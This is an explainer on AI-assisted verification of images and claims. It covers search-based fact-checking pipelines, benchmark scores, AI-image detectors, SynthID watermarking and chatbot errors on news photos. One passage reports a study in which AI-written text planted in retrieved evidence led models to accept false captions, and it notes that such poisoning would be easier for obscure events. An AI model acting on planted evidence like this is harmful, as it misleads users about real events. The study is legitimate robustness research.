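A web search can settle a claim that the image and text leave open, for example by finding the Kelderby flood photo on a page from 2019. In one recent test of eight models, searching cut the average error of six by 39% to 64%. Other tests found much smaller gains. The benefit depends on whether the search finds the right page and whether the model recognises it among irrelevant ones.

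### From a claim to a verdict

In Cao and colleagues' shared task, research teams competed to build programs for the same test. The organizers supplied a simple baseline program whose steps are typical. Suppose it receives a still from the Kelderby video with the caption about the flood wall.

A language model first writes five questions, using annotators' questions for three similar claims as examples. Here they might include "Where did this image appear before 9 October 2026?" and "Did the river at Kelderby burst its banks that day?" The program then chooses how to answer each one. If the answer should be visible, such as the name over a shop, the program uses a multimodal model to analyse the picture. It uses text from pages found by a reverse image search for questions about the picture's history, and pages from ordinary text searches for questions about the flood itself.

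Either search may return far more text than the model needs, so the program keeps the 30 passages that share the most words with the question. Rare words count for more, so "Kelderby" would outweigh "river". The model answers each question from those passages. It then considers all the answers together, chooses one of four verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence) and writes a justification.

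The stronger entries ranked passages by embeddings as well as by matching words, because embeddings can match different wordings of the same idea. If the question asked about burst banks, word matching alone would miss a passage saying that water came over the embankment. Two teams used the answer to one question to help decide the next. For example, if the image search found a page from 2019, the program could then ask about floods that year.

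The test excludes all fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim, so that a program can't find the published fact-check and copy its verdict. Someone who asks a chatbot about a week-old video has no reason to exclude those pages.

Software cannot read many of the pages that searches find. Cao and colleagues collected pages in advance to save the teams the cost of searching, but their software extracted text from only 64% of the 786,022 pages that text searches found for the test claims, and from 80% of the 9,717 pages found by reverse image searches. Some sites required a login, and others yielded only menus and cookie notices. The HUMANE team reopened the pages in an automated browser and gained 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more about the images. Another team added Google Lens as a second reverse image search because a single search engine sometimes finds nothing.

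### When the search results mislead

Adding search results to a model's input can create new mistakes. *CMIE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on NewsCLIPpings, a dataset that pairs news captions with either the original photo or a swapped one. Including the titles of web pages where each photo had appeared raised accuracy from 83% to 85%. GPT-4o caught 86% of the false pairs, up from 76%, but accepted 83% of the true ones, down from 89%.

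Many of the titles had little to do with the caption. A genuine photo of the Kelderby flood might also appear on a page titled "Our readers' best pictures of the year". GPT-4o tended to compare the caption with the title instead of the photo, so an irrelevant title could make a true caption look false.

Li and colleagues' program, CMIE, first has the model explain why the picture and the caption might belong together. The model then scores each title's relevance to that explanation and considers the scores in its verdict. This raised accuracy to 91%.

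*HiEAG* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective program, which picks the single most useful caption from the search results, rewrites it as a full sentence and gives it to a model trained for the task. On the same test, that model scored 78.9% without evidence and 83.0% with unselected evidence. Selecting one item raised the score to 87.7%. Rewriting that item and training the model to explain its verdicts raised the score to 89.9%. Accuracy fell when the program gave the model two or three items instead of one.

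Retrieved pictures can also reduce accuracy. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) reports a test in which four models checked written claims using text evidence that fact-checkers had cited. Adding a picture from an automated search lowered accuracy for all four, including drops from 64.2% to 63.0% for GPT-4o and from 49.6% to 41.2% for Llama 3.2. Even the fact-checkers' own pictures lowered it slightly.

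Scores around 90% on NewsCLIPpings overstate how well these methods would work on real posts. A reverse image search often finds the news article that a photo came from. If the caption is true, the search returns almost the same words, so a program can succeed just by comparing the wording. In *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026) report that a simple similarity-based program scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings with web evidence and 80.5% on VERITE, but its F1 score on real posts from X was 53.4%, close to guessing.

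### Credit only for verdicts with evidence

In the shared task, a program that answered "refuted" every time would be right about 78.1% of the 352 test claims, because fact-checkers mostly write about false ones. Cao and colleagues therefore gave credit for a correct verdict only if the program had also found enough of the evidence that human annotators had recorded:

evidence score = recorded items found / all recorded items

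The score had to pass 0.3. If there are three recorded items, about the average, one match is enough, but if there are four, a program needs two matches. A program that always answered "refuted" and supplied no evidence would score zero.

Six teams entered the final round. The table gives each program's average evidence score, then the share of claims on which it earned credit, overall and for three of the verdicts.

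| Team | Evidence score | All 352 claims | 275 refuted | 49 supported | 21 not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.5358 | 0.5455 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.4629 | 0.5369 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| AIC CTU | 0.3251 | 0.3466 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| XxP | 0.2703 | 0.2557 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| REVEAL | 0.2771 | 0.2358 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| fv | 0.1626 | 0.1591 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
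| Baseline | 0.1707 | 0.1136 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

HUMANE earned credit on 192 claims and the baseline on 40. But on the 21 claims where the correct verdict was "not enough evidence", HUMANE earned credit on none and the baseline on four. Those numbers are too small to rank the teams, though every team did badly on these claims. The remaining seven claims had conflicting evidence. HUMANE earned credit on two of them, and no other team earned credit on any.

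The contest was easier than an open search in one respect, because the pages collected in advance included the ones the annotators had cited. The evidence scores are also unreliable, because they relied on a language model to identify matches. When participants rated samples of the evidence by hand, their ratings of how much it covered correlated at only 0.31 with the automatic scores, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For HUMANE's evidence, the correlation with the automatic scores was 0.06. The teams still ranked in largely the same order under the human ratings.

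Despite these faults, the rule addresses a real problem, because a program can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo that people said showed 26 corrupt politicians about to be executed in China. The paper's program correctly called the claim false, but it cited a page of stock photos of death-row inmates and general background on China's anti-corruption campaign. A reader could confirm the verdict only from the photo's original caption, which the human fact-checker had found. It says the photo shows convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004.

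### Claims newer than the training data

Filtering search results by date doesn't prevent data leakage, which happens when a model has already learned the verdict on a test claim from its training data. Rothermel and colleagues try to avoid leakage by adding 1,000 claims every quarter to VERITAS, a collection of 25,000 claims in 54 languages with 8,692 images and 5,334 videos. They plan to continue until at least the end of 2028. Half of the claims are true. Published fact-checks contain very few true claims, so language models made most of the true ones in VERITAS by correcting false claims.

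Each of the separate VERITAS scores, like the overall one, runs from −1 (clearly negative) to +1 (clearly positive), and 0 means full uncertainty. To grade a model, Rothermel and colleagues compare its overall score *s* for each of *N* claims with the reference score *r*:

mean squared error = (1/*N*) Σ (*s* − *r*)²

If the reference is +1, an answer of +1 costs nothing, 0 costs 1 and −1 costs 4. A model that always answers 0 therefore has an error of about 1. The squares make overconfidence expensive. If a claim has probability *p* of holding up, and its reference score will be either +1 or −1, the expected cost of answering *s* is:

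*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)(1 + *s*)²

The expected loss is lowest at *s* = 2*p* − 1. A model with 70% confidence should answer +0.4, which gives an expected loss of 0.84. Answering +1 would raise the expected loss to 1.2, which is worse than always answering 0.

The next table shows results on claims from the first quarter of 2026, all newer than the models' training data. Accuracy is the share of claims for which the model's score fell in the correct third of the scale (negative, uncertain or positive). With search, a model could run up to five queries per claim and read up to three full pages per query.

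| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.887 | 0.318 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.675 | 0.360 | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
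| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 44.2% | 50.2% |

Without search, Gemini 3 Flash was right far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a larger error, because its wrong answers were more extreme. Search helped both. The lowest error, 0.183, is equivalent to completely reversing one answer in every 22 and getting the rest exactly right. That is still above 0.1, which Rothermel and colleagues consider a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking. More recent models may do better.

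Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the plain search tool than with DEFAME, an elaborate fact-checking system designed for multimodal claims. Its error with DEFAME was 0.282. Claims with videos were the hardest for almost every model. All models except Gemini received only five frames and a transcript of each video.

The effect of leakage shows up in a separate sample of 2,500 claims from 2020 to early 2026. Without search, the models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before their training data ended to above 0.8 on later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose on claims without pictures, so the growing share of video doesn't explain the increase.

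Old claims can also make search look less useful than it is, because the model may already have learned the answers. Search reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's error by 0.075 on the mixed sample but by 0.248 on the newest claims.

The shared task can't show much about leakage, because only 22 of its test claims date from after January 2025, when the training data of HUMANE's model ended. HUMANE did better on those claims, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.53 on the older ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find.

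### Finding evidence and using it

A wrong verdict after a search could mean that the program missed the evidence or that it misread what it found. *RW-Post* helps to distinguish these two failures. Xu and colleagues took 1,268 posts with images from Snopes fact-checks and asked for one of three verdicts: true, false or unproven. GPT-4o-mini got 34.5% right from the post and image alone, and 83.8% when it was also given a fixed set of evidence from the Snopes articles. AgentFact, a program that used the same model but had to search the open web, got 57.8% right, a little under half the improvement that the supplied evidence gave. Two other search programs got 46.5% and 42.1%.

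A professional fact-checker had already found the fixed evidence and discarded everything irrelevant, so it represents an unusually good search. A language model then extracted the items from the finished fact-checks and described them, so the descriptions may include some of the checker's reasoning. The open-web programs also had an advantage, because they could use pages that appeared after the post. Xu and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites but allowed any other page from before the date of the fact-check.

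Evidence mainly helped GPT-4o-mini identify false claims. It correctly labelled 7.5% of them when given only the text of the posts, and 84.0% with the fixed evidence. But the share of unproven claims it labelled correctly fell from 49.3% to 31.0%.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that evidence helped much less on X-POSE, their collection of 5,704 posts from X. The labels come from Community Notes, which X users write to add context to posts. The researchers left out posts with edited or AI-made images, so the false ones mostly pair real photos with false text. A model rewrote each post as a clear claim, searched the web using its text and image, and extracted the relevant passages.

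Their program, TRENT, then compares the post's text with the passages, its image with the passages, and the text with the image. They call this evidence triangulation. One post claimed that a photo showed a congresswoman training at an Al Qaeda camp. According to the search results, the photo was taken in 1978 and the congresswoman was born in 1982, and refuting the claim required both dates.

TRENT had an F1 score of 63.1%, compared with 59.2% without any web evidence. Commercial models given the same passages scored between 56.4% and 61.3%, but, unlike TRENT, they had not been trained on these posts. Some apparent errors are probably faults in the labels. For instance, one note treated a joke about a president behind bulletproof glass as misinformation, and most users who rated the note found it unhelpful. TRENT's score rose to 70.8% on posts whose notes at least 90% of raters found helpful.

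The two studies differ on which kind of search matters more. In an earlier version of AgentFact, removing text search cut accuracy from 57.0% to 37.3%, while removing reverse image search cut it only to 53.4%. For TRENT, on posts with at least 80% agreement, removing text-search evidence lowered the score from 67.4% to 66.1%, while removing image-search evidence lowered it to 61.5%. A photo's history matters most when a real photo is paired with false text, which is the kind of post in X-POSE.

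### What search cannot fix

Ten minutes after someone uploads the Kelderby video, there may be no earlier copy or news report to find. Even for the posts in X-POSE, most of them from 2023 or later, the search found no relevant passage in 919 cases (16%).

Waiting can help, because the evidence often appears later. Of the articles that Papadopoulos and colleagues retrieved, 49.9% were newer than the post they concerned. When the researchers removed those articles, TRENT's score fell only to 62.2%. It was 60.1% when they also trained it on older posts and tested it on the newest. These stricter tests roughly approximate the position of a user who asks about a video on the day it appears, though someone may have updated a page after the claim without changing its date.

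A search can also return several pages that repeat the same mistake. Suppose a page that supports a caption is three times as likely to turn up if the caption is true as if it is false. Five independent pages would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3⁵, or 243. If four of them copied the fifth, the ratio would be only 3. Programs that count supporting pages can easily miss the difference between copies and independent pages.

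In one X-POSE case, a post mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine", but the photo showed a building at the University of Ottawa. The search found a partisan website making the same false claim, and TRENT classified the post as accurate. Papadopoulos and colleagues had removed sites with poor credibility ratings, but about half of the remaining pages came from unrated sites. They also removed the major social media platforms, partly to keep the Community Notes out of the evidence. This improved the results overall, but it would also exclude the original upload of a video if a resident had posted it on Facebook.

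Generative AI makes it cheap to produce both new versions of a picture and web pages that support a false story. The team behind CMIE tested the effect of each on six systems in a paper for AAAI 2026, an AI conference. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Drifting Away from Truth*, started with photos and captions from NewsCLIPpings. They replaced each photo with an AI-made variation showing much the same scene, which made it harder for a search to find matching pages. They then added AI-written text to the evidence, supporting false captions or contradicting true ones. The table gives the accuracy at each stage. (LEMMA is a program that writes its own search queries.)

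| System | Original photo | AI-made variation | Variation with planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 90.9% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 79.6% | 68.9% | 41.9% |

The drop in the middle column is partly due to how Li and colleagues labelled the pairs. They still labelled a true caption "real" after replacing its photo with an AI-made variation. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 35.7% of these pairs, down from 75.6% with the original photos, but there is a good case for rejecting an artificial picture of a real event.

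The planted text reduced accuracy more clearly, leaving three of the six systems below 50%, which is worse than guessing. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected a caption about the racehorse trainer Nicky Henderson because the picture of a horse seemed unrelated to it. When the researchers put an invented sentence about Henderson's victory at the top of the evidence, the model accepted the caption.

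These systems are now old. The researchers also inserted the text directly into the evidence, so the experiment does not measure how hard it would be to get a fake page into real search results. That would probably be easier for a flood in a small town than for a famous horse race, because fewer genuine pages would compete with the fake one.

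## Can software tell generated or altered media from camera recordings?

If a search finds no earlier copy of a picture, the pixels may still contain evidence of how it was made. Detectors look for patterns learned from examples of generated and altered images. They can examine any picture but make many mistakes on the kind that people share during news events. Watermark readers, which look for a particular signal that an AI tool hid in the picture, make far fewer mistakes but only work on output from tools that add that signal.

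### What a detector learns

Developers build a detector by training a neural network on many labelled camera photographs and generated images. Some of the patterns it learns are too faint to see. Many generators, for instance, compute a picture on a small grid and enlarge it, which can leave regular textures that a camera would not produce. Other patterns are visible, such as melted-looking cars or garbled lettering. An altered patch may also have different noise from the rest of the photo. The detector gives each new picture a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags it if the score passes a threshold such as 0.5.

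Ordinary sharing can destroy the faint patterns, because compression and resizing remove fine detail and a screenshot often involves both. Cropping can remove the part of the picture that contained the evidence. A new generator may also leave patterns that were missing from the training examples.

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten detectors on nine existing test collections. They mostly report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of AI images detected and the share of real photographs accepted. Guessing would score 50%. One detector, B-Free, scored 97.0% on Synthbuster, a standard collection of generated images, but 71.9% on RRDataset, which includes images that were shared on platforms or recaptured from screens. The collections differ in other ways too, so sharing and recapture may not explain the whole gap. On EvalGEN, which includes images from newer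 generators, four of the ten detectors missed more than 40% of the images, while two others caught nearly all.

### Results on pictures that people shared

Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and Karageorgiou (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected real and AI-generated images from major social media platforms. Detectors that did very well on controlled test sets struggled with this collection, named ITW-SM. The researchers then adjusted the design of several detectors and raised their AUC by an average of 26.87%. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random AI image a higher score than a random real one.)

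Some detectors now do well on ITW-SM. OmniAID, published in 2026, has a balanced accuracy of 95.7%. But the AI images in ITW-SM came from accounts and communities that openly share generated content, and people passing off fakes as news may choose less obviously fake pictures.

For their own test, Yu and colleagues followed news events and fact-checks to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images in circulation. They added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for each AI image, such as a creator's admission or a published investigation. The researchers didn't use detectors to choose the images, because doing so would have biased the test.

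The table shows nine of the 24 systems they tested. The general multimodal models have no ITW-SM scores.

| System | Type | AI images detected | False alarms on photographs | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on ITW-SM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General multimodal model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% | – |
| Kimi K3 | General multimodal model | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General multimodal model | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% | – |
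| UniGenDet | Multimodal model trained for detection | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% | 85.3% |
| B-Free | Detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% | 89.7% |
| OmniAID | Detector | 30.8% | 5.8% | 62.5% | 95.7% |
| PE-518 | Detector | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% | 91.3% |
| FakeVLM | Multimodal model trained for detection | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% | 71.2% |
| PGC | Detector | 15.5% | 14.6% | 50.5% | 75.1% |

On average, the ten detectors tested caught 27.6% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the real photographs. FakeVLM caught the most AI images, but it also flagged half the real photographs, so its flags are almost useless. PGC flagged real photographs nearly as often as AI images.

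A lower threshold would catch more AI images but also raise more false alarms. It would not close the gap with the older tests, because the detectors became worse at ranking AI images above real ones. Their AUC was 7 to 45 percentage points below their averages on the older collections.

Ordinary users may get different error rates from these. The test includes only AI images whose origin someone had documented. Its real photographs have photographers' credits or editorial and archive records, so false alarms could be more or less common on a compressed phone picture from a group chat.

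### Multimodal models as detectors

The eight general multimodal models had the best averages in the test, at 51.9% detection and 5.6% false alarms, though they were not built for this task. Yu and colleagues asked them for a verdict from the image alone, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low where possible. More reasoning or a newer model might improve the results.

Part of the general models' advantage came from reading text and recognizing events. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture as real because the light and terrain looked right. For 126 of the AI images, the researchers had both the whole social media post and a crop of just the picture. Cropping raised the detectors' average detection rate by 5 percentage points but lowered the general models' average rate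 by 12.8 points.

The general models' detection rate fell most, by 44.8 points, on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible logo, and text describing the claim. It rose by about one point on the 35 posts where cropping removed neither. Cropping a picture to give the model a clearer view may therefore remove the best evidence, so sending both the original and the crop is safer.

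*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports worse results for videos. Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, made 20 fake videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and used a free tool to remove the visible Sora logo. They gave each video to three chatbots and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which produced 40 answers per chatbot. The table shows how often each chatbot failed to identify the video as AI-generated.

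| Chatbot | Without the visible logo | With the visible logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

In one answer, Grok attributed a video with its logo intact to "Sora News", which does not exist. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

The failure rates include answers in which the chatbot declined to judge, which is more useful than calling a fake real. NewsGuard tested no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The results still show that the chatbots relied heavily on a logo that anyone can remove.

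### The Bondi Beach image

A fake picture that spread after the December 2025 attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach, Australia, shows how these errors can affect people. The attack killed 15 people and wounded Arsen Ostrovsky, a lawyer who gave a television interview with blood on his face. The AI-generated picture showed a make-up artist painting fake blood on a smiling man who looked like him, and people shared it as proof that the attack was staged.

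Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* reports that Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all called the AI-generated picture real. ChatGPT cited its "natural human anatomy", although the make-up artist seemed to have an extra finger. Three free detectors were also wrong. One gave a 9% chance that the picture was AI-generated, another returned a "quite confident" verdict that no AI was used, and the third gave a 99.4% chance that it was real.

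Detection systems often fail on the same pictures, so several that agree may all be wrong. In the test by Yu and colleagues, 96 of the 600 AI images fooled at least three quarters of the systems of every type. Combining different types can still help. B-Free caught 79 of the roughly 240 AI images that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed. Flagging every picture that either system flagged would have raised detection from Gemini's 60% to about 73%, with false alarms on at most 4.7% of photographs. Many other pairs did worse than the better system alone, because the extra false alarms outweighed the extra detections.

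Gizmodo settled the Bondi case with a watermark. Gemini can check for SynthID, an invisible signal that Google's image tools add to their output, and it found that signal in the fake.

### How often a flag is right

The value of a detector's flag also depends on how many of the pictures it examines are generated. Suppose 2% of the images in a feed are generated, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. Out of 10,000 images:

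- 200 are generated, and the detector flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 are real, and the detector flags 490 of them.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated images and wrongly flags 5% of camera photos. In a set of 10,000 images, 200 of them generated, it would flag 670, of which only 180, or about 27%, would be generated. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 raises the odds that a flagged image is generated from 1:49 to 18:49. If a fact-checking organisation used the same detector on doubtful pictures, a quarter of them generated, about 86% of its flags would be right.

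That hypothetical detector is better than most real ones. At the average rates of the ten detectors tested by Yu and colleagues, under 5% of flagged images in the feed would be generated, compared with about 44% at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates. In either case, a platform that labelled every flagged image as AI would put that label on more real photos than generated images.

### How a watermark works

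SynthID uses two neural networks that Google trained together. The encoder makes small changes all over a finished picture, and the decoder checks for them later. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any generator. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the training as a search for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise the average of

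ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture, *f*(*x*) is the marked copy and τ is a random change such as a crop or a filter. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder misses the mark in a changed copy or finds one in an unmarked picture. The distance *d* measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference the designers allow. A stronger mark would survive more damage but be easier to see.

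Gowal and colleagues tested a version of the SynthID watermark that Google offers to partners, using 10,000 photographs and 30 common kinds of change, including crops, compression, noise and overlaid text. They set the decoder's threshold so that it falsely reported a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. It then found 99.98% of the real watermarks, or 99.72% when they applied each change at its harshest setting. The best competing system found 90.6% and 83.4%, respectively. SynthID did worst on combinations of changes at their harshest settings, where it found 98.1% of the watermarks.

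The decoder can also abstain. It compares a picture's score with those of known unmarked pictures and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being tested, *p* is 0.05%, which is strong evidence of a mark. A similar calculation using pictures known to be marked shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked picture. If the score is not unusual for either group, the software can report that the result is unclear.

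Watermarks have survived ordinary sharing online. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark in a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed was still readable after people had shared screenshots of the picture on Reddit and X. But Google warns on its help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

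Deliberate attacks are harder to resist than ordinary changes. Gowal and colleagues list attempts to remove a mark, for example by having another AI model redraw the picture, or to forge one on a genuine photo. They consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks require more resources. Their figures for ordinary changes therefore don't apply to deliberate attacks.

### A found mark and a missing mark

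In December 2025, an X account posted a picture of Donald Trump leaning on a walker and captioned it as a leak. For *Image Showing President Trump Using Walker Is NOT Real*, Duke gave the picture to Gemini, which reported a SynthID watermark covering most or all of the content. Duke could therefore reject the picture without relying on visual clues such as hands or shadows. The watermark meant the picture was not evidence that Trump had used a walker, but it did not show whether he had ever used one.

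The Trump and Bondi pictures were easy cases for this method because their makers had used Google tools. It is hard to know what share of generated images carry a readable mark, but suppose half do. With the error rates from Google's test, a check would find a mark in about 50% of generated images and 0.1% of real ones, a likelihood ratio of 500. Finding no mark would be only twice as likely for a real picture as for a generated one. The table shows how each result would change the probability that a picture is generated.

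| Before the check | Mark found | No mark found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 33% |

Someone who thinks a picture is as likely to be generated as not should remain fairly unsure if a watermark check finds nothing, because its maker may have used a tool that adds no watermark or may have removed it.

The user may also have chosen a tool that can't read the mark in the file. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Gemini can read only Google's marks, and OpenAI's checking page only OpenAI's. The SynthID Detector website, which Google opened to everyone in October 2026, reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow.

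A chatbot can also misreport the result of a watermark check. The Intercept (2026) got inconsistent answers from Gemini about whether a White House photo of a crying activist contained Google's watermark. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini could confuse the results for different files in the same chat. The dedicated website avoids these chatbot errors.

A detected watermark is not always conclusive. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google then updated the tool. The denials are a reason to treat the 0.1% figure with some caution, though they don't prove that the detector was wrong. A watermark can also conflict with a Content Credential in the same file.

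### Photos that are partly AI

A SynthID mark shows that an AI tool processed a picture, but the tool may have invented the whole scene or changed only a small part of it. On 28 November 2026, the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching football with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker found a SynthID mark in it. Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family photos in the background. He posted another version with those photos blocked out, and the checker found no mark in it.

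Software edited Khanna's first picture, but labeling it "AI-generated" would be misleading. It is more useful to ask what the software changed and whether the claim depends on that change. The blurred family photos have no bearing on whether he watched the game with his father. The case also suggests that anyone could easily discredit a genuine photo by making a trivial change with an AI editor and then pointing to the watermark.

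AI "enhancement" can do more damage because the software adds detail that the camera did not record. Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) describes a sharp picture of people arrested near a British airbase, which somebody had probably made from a blurry photo of the arrest. The arrest was real, but the sharp faces can't reliably identify anyone. After an immigration agent shot a woman named Renee Good, people asked Grok to reveal the agent's face, and according to PolitiFact it produced a picture of a different person.

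Edits to signs raise a similar concern. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* covers a photo from a Scottish National Party event in which a billboard was noticeably brighter than in other photos of the scene. The party said it had edited the picture to make the billboard clearer and that the people were real, but did not directly answer whether it had used AI. If somebody enhanced the distant shop sign in the Kelderby photo and the software invented the lettering, a checker could search for a shop that never existed.

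Small edits can also reverse what a photo seems to prove. In one picture from the collection by Yu and colleagues, somebody had removed two vehicles parked in front of a shop. A Chinese newspaper reported that the edited photo was used as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edit. The collection has 20 such pairs, and for 17 of them most systems accepted both versions.

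The SynthID Detector can highlight the parts of a picture that carry a watermark, which may help locate an edit. This won't help if the editing tool redraws and watermarks the whole picture, even to change one corner. In that case, the surest way to find out what changed is to compare the picture with the original.

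## How have chatbots gone wrong when asked about news pictures?

Chatbots tested in 2025 mostly failed to find the originals of news photos, which are usually easy to find because many newspapers have published them with a caption and the photographer's name. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar ran the test for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, and CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports the results. They showed ten pictures by professional photojournalists to seven chatbots and asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and what its source was. The chatbots were ChatGPT o4-mini-high, ChatGPT GPT-5 Thinking, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Only 14 of the 280 queries (5%) produced the right place, date and photographer.

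The researchers put 280 queries to seven chatbots about ten photos, so each chatbot probably faced each photo four times. Puzhakkal (2025), in *OSINT Pulse*, calls the queries questions, but they probably weren't four different questions about each photo, since an answer about the date alone could not have earned credit for the photographer. More likely they were repeated attempts under different conditions. The researchers tried some chatbots with and without a longer "deep research" mode, and used both downloaded photos and screenshots. GPT-5 was fully right just over a quarter of the time. If it received 40 of the queries, it got about 11 fully right, which leaves about three fully correct answers for the other six chatbots combined.

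### Searching for a description

The chatbots, with the occasional exception of GPT-5, seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words. Most never searched for the picture itself, as a reverse image search does by turning the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looking for a match in a database.

Chatbots sometimes identify news pictures correctly. In October 2024, Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press photographed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia. Perplexity picked out a Spanish-looking number plate, southern European stonework and muddy brown water in the photo. It searched for floods that matched these clues, then for photographers who had covered them, and got every detail right. It did not get every detail right for any of the other nine photos.

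Grok used many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". Because the other clues pointed to Europe, it concluded that the picture showed floods in Venice, Italy. People often wear shirts that name faraway places, so the shirt was about as likely to turn up in Valencia as in Venice and should hardly have changed the odds.

A description can also be accurate and still lead to the wrong picture. One of the ten photos shows a wrecked house in Azgour, Morocco, after the earthquake of September 2023. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high placed it in Ukraine because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" also describes a photo of a shelled home in Kharkiv. If 50 published photos fit a description and nothing else separates them, each has a 2% chance of being the right one.

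The chatbots got the place right more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. An early mistake usually led to others. For example, most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a May 2025 photo of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for an earlier pope, usually Francis, so they looked for the wrong year and the wrong photographer.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about today's chatbots. GPT-5 already did better than the others, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and gave links to pages that included the photo.

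### Full Fact's list of errors

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims it was checking, just before it published each fact-check. For each claim, reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and sent it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before the fact-check went online and six after. The table sorts the 33 earlier errors by type.

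| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generated or edited media called real | 14 | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window |
| Fiction taken for real footage | 2 | ChatGPT took a video game clip for Israeli missile defences |
| Real media linked to the wrong event | 10 | Grok and two Gemini models placed a Russian gas explosion in Belfast |
| Real footage called AI-generated | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates |
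| Errors about something other than a picture or video | 6 | Grok denied that Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales |

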